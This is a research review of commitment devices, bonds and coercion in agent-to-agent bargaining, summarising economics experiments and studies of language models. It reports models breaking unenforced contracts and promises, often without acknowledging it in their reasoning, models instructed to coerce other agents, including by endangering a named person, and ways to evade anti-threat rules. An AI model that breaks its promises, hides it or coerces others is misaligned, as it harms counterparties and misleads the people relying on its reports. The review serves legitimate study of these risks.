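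Anyone may challenge a delivery within a set period and earn a reward for proving fraud, and Sharma considers the risk that a cheating seller will bribe the challenger to keep quiet. The buyer has first claim on the bond. If the seller in the example has already received the full 180 dollars, the buyer takes the whole 18-dollar bond and an outside challenger recovers only its costs, so even a small bribe would pay the challenger more than reporting the fraud. But PACT also lets the buyer bring a challenge, and a buyer who could recover 18 dollars would want at least that much to stay silent.

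In the opposite case, which the draft doesn't discuss, a challenger demands money for not opening a dispute against an honest seller. In the example contract, a dispute may last up to a day, and the seller's bond stays locked until it ends. PACT lets the service holding the money require a deposit that unsuccessful challengers lose, which would make this threat more expensive. The deposit is optional because it would also discourage honest challengers.

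*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it, but risks the investor using it without paying. Suppose the idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor keeps it secret and gets 40.

In the proposal, the inventor and the investor can hand the negotiation to AI agents inside attested hardware. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor's agent reveals the idea to it inside the hardware. If both agents accept a price, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. If either exits, the hardware deletes everything. The two sides split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

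The idea must not be worth more than the hardware can protect. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers, so that none can steal it alone. Suppose three would have to collude, each has an even chance of getting caught, and each would pay a penalty of 10 if any of them were caught. They would escape detection one time in eight, and each would then gain a third of the idea's value. The expected penalty for each is 8.75, so theft is unprofitable as long as the idea is worth no more than 210. With a single provider, the limit would be 10.

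The proposal protects the inventor against theft, but takes the inventor's fallback of 40 as given. If the investor could credibly threaten to make the idea worthless to the inventor without a deal, an equal split of the gain would give each side 50, and the hardware would enforce that deal. The investor could also misuse the budget, which is meant to limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. If the investor proved that its agent could pay no more than 41, the inventor would have to choose between accepting 41 and falling back on 40.

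Coercion seems to be a gap in the field. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong et al., 2026) sets out 17 kinds of requirement for markets where agents trade without a central platform. They include resistance to collusion, to persuasion and to groups that try to capture the dispute process, but none is specifically about threats. Under the persuasion requirement, rewording the same facts shouldn't change an agent's decision. A credible threat changes the facts, so an agent that gives in to one still meets this requirement. Another requirement is that each agent does at least as well as its outside option, and a ransom meets that too if the outside option is the threatened harm.

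### Requiring both parties to agree

AESP, PACT and the NDAI proposal all require both parties' consent. A buyer will sign a contract that makes the seller forfeit money for failing to deliver. But in the earlier extortion example, Bob has no reason to sign a contract that makes Alice forfeit money unless she wipes out his savings. Requiring consent therefore appears to allow promises and block threats.

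However, Alice can sign the contract with an accomplice instead. Schelling's house buyer did much the same by betting with a third party, so the seller never had to agree to the bet. PACT rejects a contract if the buyer and seller have the same identifier, but it can't detect whether two different identifiers belong to people working together. An operator could demand a signature from anyone whose behaviour affects the penalty. Alice could get around this by making the penalty depend on her own account balance, which will rise by $1,000 only if Bob pays.

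The rule also blocks defensive commitments. Bob couldn't protect himself with a program that never pays extortionists, because Alice wouldn't agree to it. Honest sellers also couldn't make binding promises to the public, such as a refund policy that covers every future customer.

### Limiting the size of bonds

A cap on bonds works best when an agent would gain more by breaking the threat than by breaking the promise. In the earlier example of one bond with two uses, the seller needed a bond of more than 3, and the responder that demanded 8 of 10 dollars needed one of at least 7. If the operator capped bonds at 4, the seller could still make its promise, but the responder could no longer credibly demand 8, because it would rather accept 5 and lose its bond than get nothing. It could credibly refuse only offers below about 4.

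The limit doesn't stop threats that are cheap to carry out. Pressing the button costs Alice $500, so a limit of $400 would keep her from binding herself to press it. If automation cut her cost to $1, she could make the threat believable with a bond of $2. She could also get around a limit by posting several bonds with different operators, unless the operators shared their records.

Honest sellers need large bonds when cheating is hard to detect. With bonds limited to 50 dollars, PACT would allow the 180-dollar contract only if the system caught at least 78 per cent of cheating. If it caught less, sellers would have to pay for better checking or turn down the work.

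### Expiry dates

An expiry date helps the target of a threat only if they can outlast the commitment. If Alice's bond lapses after a week and Bob can disconnect the button for that long, he can ignore her. But if she loses the bond unless she presses the button within an hour of his refusal, she will press it long before the bond lapses. She could also get around a required expiry date by writing a contract that renews itself.

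Shorter commitments reduce the delay when two agents have made incompatible demands, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's later model. A time limit on the negotiation itself can favor the agent that makes the last offer, because it is in the position of the proposer in the ultimatum game. If waiting does little harm, that agent can reject every earlier offer and then offer almost nothing. AESP ends talks after ten rounds or 24 hours by default, and the alternating-offers schema for A2A also fixes a final turn.

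A seller's bond has to last until the buyer has checked the work, and these waiting periods can add up when agents hire other agents. PACT requires every subcontract to be fully settled before the period for challenging the main contract ends. If every contract used the limits in PACT's example, an hour for challenges and a day for disputes, each subcontractor would have to finish more than a day before the agent that hired it. In a chain of five subcontracts, the last subcontractor would have to finish more than five days before the main contractor.

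### Letting agents pay to withdraw

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies contracts that either party can leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. A contract between automated agents can't list every event that might make it a bad deal, and sometimes only one side can observe such an event and may lie about it. A fixed penalty avoids both problems because each agent decides for itself whether leaving is worth paying it.

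Suppose a firm hires a contractor for 100 dollars, and either can withdraw by paying the other 20. The firm then finds someone who will do the job for 70. Withdrawing would save it 30 and cost 20, for a gain of 10. But if the contractor withdrew first, the firm would save 30 and collect 20, for a gain of 50. So the firm does better to wait if it thinks the contractor is more than 20 per cent likely to withdraw. The contractor may reason the same way, so a contract can survive even though both would gain by paying to end it.

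Despite this reluctance, Sandholm and Lesser showed that such contracts can give both parties a higher expected payoff than fully binding ones, and can make possible deals that neither side would otherwise accept. Honest users give up some security in return. A withdrawal may hurt the party left behind more than it helps the one who leaves, even after the penalty.

A price for withdrawing also weakens threats that are expensive to carry out. If Alice could cancel her commitment by paying Bob $300, she would pay rather than spend $500 pressing the button. Bob would then profit from refusing her, whereas with an ordinary bond the money might go to someone else. If the price were $600, she would press the button. She could also undo the rule's effect by posting a separate bond that she would forfeit if she withdrew.

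In a sealed-offer exchange, letting agents pay to lower their demands could save some deals that would otherwise fail, but it would encourage greedier demands. Suppose an agent whose demand clashes with the other's can pay the other 10 dollars to lower it. If A demanded 70 and B demanded 50, A could pay and lower its demand to 50, leaving it with 40 instead of nothing. If B had demanded 30, A would have got the full 70. Demanding 70 instead of 50 therefore risks 10 to gain 20, which is worthwhile if more than a third of opponents demand 30 and the rest demand 50. Without the option to pay, more than 71 per cent would have to demand 30. If both agents demanded 70, each would want the other to pay and back down.

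### Forgetting past offers

*Conditional Recall* considers agents that can prove they have forgotten something. Its hypothetical example is a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that someone has taken it. An AI agent in attested hardware could do something similar by deleting its records. This is the only proposal discussed here that directly addresses coercion.

In its main example, a criminal gang demands money from a different business each day. An owner can offer a large or small payment, and the gang either accepts or kills the owner. Killing gains the gang nothing that day, but it frightens later owners into paying more. If one owner forgets the earlier murders, the gang will still kill that owner to frighten the others. But if all the owners forget together and the gang knows it, a murder no longer builds a reputation. There is then an equilibrium in which the owners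 offer small payments and the gang accepts them.

This defence works only against threats that rely on reputation. An extortionist with a verifiable bond can convince a target who remembers nothing. The gang could also restore its reputation by showing the owners old newspapers. If businesses erased all their records of past dealings, honest traders would lose the reputations they had earned.

Forgetting can also help one side dictate terms. *Conditional Recall* describes a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 for a rug that the seller values at $2,000. The buyer offers $4,000 and the seller asks for $10,000. Each might be too stubborn to move, and the longer one holds out, the more the other believes that it is stubborn. They normally waste time waiting for each other to give in.

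If the buyer visibly keeps forgetting how long they have been bargaining, the seller can never convince the buyer of its stubbornness by waiting, so it accepts $4,000. This avoids the delay but gives the buyer $8,000 of the $10,000 gain. If both sides could forget in this way, both might hold out forever.

Even a promise to forget may leave the other party worse off. Suppose a customer visits a shop on two days and would pay the same amount on both, anywhere from nothing to $10. If the shop remembers the first visit, it charges $3 on the first day, then $6 on the second if the customer bought and $3 if not. A customer who expects this sometimes refuses to buy on the first day, and the shop earns $4.50 on average. If the shop can prove that it forgets, it charges $5 both days and earns $5 on average. The customer's average gain falls from $3.25 to $2.50.

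Forgetting is useful in ordinary bargaining, where an agent may hesitate to make a generous offer if the other side can reject it and treat it as the starting point next time. The NDAI hardware removes that risk by deleting the offers from failed talks, but the deletion is only as reliable as the hardware. *Conditional Recall* notes that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. An agent that has leaked a copy of an offer can appear to forget it and still use it later.

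## What people and language models do when they can commit

When experimenters let responders in an ultimatum game bind themselves to a demand, most asked for about half, rather than almost everything as assumed in the examples so far.

### Dividing 12 euros

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Germany divide 12 euros in pairs. If a pair made no deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so each deal created a gain of 10. Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Each student played one of three versions:

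- In the plain ultimatum game, the proposer made an offer without knowing the lowest amount the responder had decided to accept.
- With responder commitment, the responder chose a binding minimum, and the proposer saw it before making an offer.
- With simultaneous commitment, both players chose binding minimums at the same time. They then saw each other's choices, and the proposer made an offer.

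If players care only about money, the proposer should take everything in the plain game. A responder who can commit should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer with the 2 it would have had anyway. The same should happen when both can commit, at least if the proposer is slightly unsure what the responder will do. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because it can wait to see the responder's minimum and then offer exactly that amount.

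No responder demanded 10, and the most common commitment was 6, an even split. The average was about 6.4, although this was estimated with a statistical model in which a commitment of 6 can mean anything from 6 to just under 7. Proposers in the plain game had almost the same incentives as responders who could commit, but they asked for considerably more, and the gap widened over the rounds.

The table gives the estimated results for the last round, in euros:

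| Version | Responder's average | Proposer's average | Deals, compared with the plain game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ultimatum game | 3.63 | 5.91 | |
| Responder commitment | 5.94 | 5.73 | 21 percentage points more |
| Simultaneous commitment | 6.05 | 6.12 | 26 percentage points more |

The last row adds up to slightly more than 12 because the averages come from fitted trends. In late rounds, almost every pair made a deal when one or both players could commit. The averages for the plain game imply that about a quarter of pairs failed to make one.

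When the responder could commit, their average earnings rose by about 2.30 euros, while the proposer's fell by about 0.20 euros, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the responder's gain therefore came from deals that would otherwise have failed. A visible minimum probably helped because the proposer no longer had to guess what the responder would accept.

This is good evidence about moderate ultimatums between strangers, but it provides little information about extortion, because a responder could refuse a deal but could not push the proposer below 2 euros. The stakes were also small, with median earnings of 11 euros. Because commitments were free and never failed, the experiment did not test Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction that both sides claim everything and clash with probability *q*².

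### Why the responders held back

Chlaß and Miettinen considered four explanations. One, a dislike of unequal payoffs, would explain the even splits but not why proposers in the plain game were much greedier than responders with similar incentives.

Another possibility is that people make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose little money by it. A proposer who faces a demand for 9 euros loses only 1 euro by refusing it, so a responder might ask for less to be safe. However, this doesn't explain why proposers also committed to an even split in the simultaneous version, when they would have done at least as well by waiting.

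The other two explanations fit the results better. One is reciprocity. A responder who commits to 6 leaves the proposer a reasonable payoff, and the proposer responds kindly. A greedier commitment leaves the proposer no good options and may provoke them into wrecking the deal. Chlaß and Miettinen compare this to an earlier experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, in which people put in less effort after someone restricted their choices.

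The remaining explanation is that people care about equal opportunities as well as equal payoffs. In the plain game, the proposer can choose from many offers while the responder can only accept or refuse. A moderate commitment makes their positions more equal. The students also took a test of moral reasoning, and those who relied more on the kind of reasoning associated with equal rights were more likely to behave as this explanation predicts.

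A responder who cares only about money might also hold back for fear of refusal. If a demand for 6 always succeeds, a demand for 9 is worthwhile only if proposers give in more than two-thirds of the time. The results therefore don't show how much responders would still hold back if they knew that proposers would never refuse a greedy demand.

People do sometimes use their advantage. In Huck and Müller's experiment, described earlier, almost all the leaders learned to do so, because the followers mostly gave in.

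### Weak penalties and hired negotiators

Chlaß and Miettinen describe a related experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders set a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for backing down, and the proposer saw both. A small penalty does little to make a demand believable, as with the buyer's bet in Schelling's house sale. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough, but many responders chose smaller ones.

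Chen and colleagues also varied whether responders knew about a commitment by the proposer before making their own. Responders behaved the same either way, which casts some doubt on the idea that agents will avoid clashes once they can see each other's commitments. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, by contrast, responders asked for about a third of a euro less when proposers could commit too.

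Fershtman and Gneezy (2001; also summarised by Chlaß and Miettinen) let players in an ultimatum game send a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Whichever side sent the delegate benefited. This is probably the closest human parallel to an owner who sends an AI agent to bargain under instructions that the other side can read. But the design left out the risk that both sides commit at once to incompatible demands.

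### Language models with binding contracts

*FRP-38* is an early study of commitment devices for language models from Flashbots, an organisation that researches blockchain markets. Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about shared resources, and could accept contracts that penalised certain actions. Contracts greatly increased cooperation in the simpler games, but results were mixed in the more complicated ones.

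In one of these games, players harvest apples and do better in the long run if they leave some unpicked. GPT-4 sometimes agreed to a contract that penalised picking nearby apples even when it stood among plenty of them, then picked them and was penalised. The other two models turned down contracts more often. An agent that signs contracts against its own interests is easy to exploit, even if nobody threatens it. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since all three models are far behind current ones.

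In 2026, Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with each model playing a copy of itself. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player that reaches the far corner gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left.

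Without contracts, the players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced the promises. On average, the models failed to keep 32 per cent of them, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models. Players may have failed to keep some promises because they had run out of chips.

In the most successful version, the players could agree before the game on which squares each would pay for. If both agreed, a program made the payments automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. The players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

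On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract written as code, and 46 per cent with one written in ordinary language and interpreted by another model. Players with ordinary-language contracts often assumed that the contract covered everything they needed and turned down other useful trades.

On half of the boards, one player could reach the goal alone while the other needed help. With the coded contracts, the weaker player's score rose by 68 per cent and the stronger player's did not change significantly. The models may have been bad at working out which squares were valuable, so this result does not show that the stronger player chose to hold back.

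Results from another type of contract support that reading. Under this contract, the players bargained directly over points, which made it easier to see who was winning. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player was due to receive any points from the other. Stronger players that used "take it or leave it" language came out 7.4 points ahead on average. This figure doesn't measure the effect of a binding ultimatum, because nothing bound those players to walk away if the other player refused, and they may have differed from other players in other ways.

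### Promises that nothing enforces

Recent models often break contracts when doing so is profitable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers in a catering business. A contract covered 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, with uncertain prices and losses in some versions. Nothing enforced the contract, and the basic instructions told each model to maximise its own payoff.

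To measure how well the models kept contracts, the researchers gave them ready-made ones and paired them with programs. One program kept its side of the contract until the other party broke theirs. Against this program, the models broke the contract first in the following share of games when they acted as suppliers:

| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% |
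| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% |
| A program designed to comply | 3% |

In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 per cent of its games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived.

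Making contracts easier to satisfy did not stop models from breaking them. But when the researchers told models not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same party again, the rate of breaking contracts fell to between about 3 and 13 per cent. The models usually earned less as a result. They were fairly good at protecting themselves, and mostly stopped cooperating once the other side had cheated.

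Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games played once, with three to five players. The researchers assigned each model a public promise, told it what the other players had promised, and let it choose privately what to do. Nothing enforced the promises, and the models broke them in 56.6 per cent of cases. When they broke a promise, they usually didn't acknowledge it in their written reasoning.

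Not all of these broken promises were harmful. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, so a player that has promised to stay at home can go to a nearly empty bar without making anyone worse off. The models also hadn't chosen their own promises, so the study is weak evidence about whether they would keep a deal they had negotiated.

Both studies suggest that agents will need enforcement for others to rely on their promises. A model that breaks a promise when keeping it would leave it worse off might also abandon a threat for the same reason. If so, binding devices would make its threats more believable too, but neither study tested this.

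### Few tests of threats

In Wyse and colleagues' game, a contract needed both players' consent. The target of a threat would refuse to consent to it, so experiments with this rule leave coercion largely untested. Smith, Guo and colleagues wrote in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) that they knew of no earlier study that specifically examined coercion between AI agents.

In their most relevant test, two AI assistants tried to arrange a meeting for their users, who preferred different times. The researchers told one assistant to coerce the other and gave it tools that could disrupt the other's work or put a named person at risk of harm. The target received alerts when the tools did damage. The coercive assistant got its user's preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent when it was told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7 per cent of the coercive runs ended without a meeting,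 which was as bad for the coercive assistant as accepting an inconvenient time.

Most of these failures happened when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the coercive assistant turned down. Some might have ended in a deal with more time, because the coercion runs stopped after eight turns and the others after twelve. When the researchers told an assistant to use persuasion instead of threats, 35 per cent of runs still ended without a meeting, and the assistant got the preferred time in 36 per cent.

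The assistant could do harm, but it could not commit to doing so if the target refused or to stopping if the target complied. The test therefore shows what models do when they have a credible ability to hurt but cannot make a credible commitment. In related tests, where an agent sought approval from an AI overseer, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception.

Models in simulated crises have stronger reasons to make threats, but again no way to bind themselves. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time.

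Threats usually failed. Payne could observe how the opponent responded to 268 of the models' nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. The opponent de-escalated after a quarter of them. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side usually did what it announced, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. But this was a single game, and GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns with similarly high credibility. The results also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. Models may be much less willing to back down when playing national leaders in a fictional war than when negotiating a purchase.

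*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 379 scenarios with the structure of Chicken, such as military stand-offs. When the models had no way to commit, 77 per cent of their choices were the best for the two sides together, which usually meant giving way. The researchers then added contracts to the scenario descriptions for six of the models. Models that were told the other side would swerve often went straight, and the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 to 38 per cent.

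The commitment to swerve existed only in the text that each model read, and both models remained free to go straight. A contract that bound both drivers to swerve would have made crashes impossible. The result shows that models will take advantage of an opponent they expect to give way, but not how they would respond to a driver who visibly could not swerve.

Existing studies also provide little evidence of how often models would give in to binding threats. In the surrogate-goal experiment, for example, Oesterheld and colleagues instructed models always to give in to highly effective threats. None of the tests described here let a model post a bond behind a threat and show that bond to the target. None repeated the German experiment by letting a language model bind itself as the responder before it received an offer.

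### Whether AI agents would hold back

The German students may have held back partly because they expected greedy demands to fail. AI agents would have the same reason for restraint when they bargain with people, or with agents that refuse unfair demands. But if an agent learned that its partners accept any deal that leaves them slightly better off, it could demand 9 euros in the 12-euro game and expect to get it, because the proposer would receive 3 instead of 2. This kind of restraint would therefore disappear in a market full of agents that accept any such deal.

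The students also seem to have cared about fairness. Language models learn from human writing and often choose cooperative actions, but this tendency is fragile. Cobben and colleagues found that adding explicit payoffs to a story made models more selfish in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Given only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91 per cent of the time. An agent that trades goods all day will probably be given its choices mostly as prices and quantities.

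An AI agent also acts for an owner, who can choose its instructions. In the catering study, a few words in the instructions changed how often the models broke their contracts. Owners who care about their reputation may ask for restraint. But Fershtman and Gneezy's results suggest that an owner could gain by sending a tougher negotiator, as long as the other side can see what motivates that negotiator.

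Developers can still reduce threats somewhat by training models not to make them. When Smith and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to coerce other agents, it made a threat in only 17 of 2,221 runs, while several models from other developers made threats in nearly every run of the overseer tests. Such training could prevent many threats by ordinary users, but it would do less to stop a determined extortionist, who can choose the model most willing to make threats.
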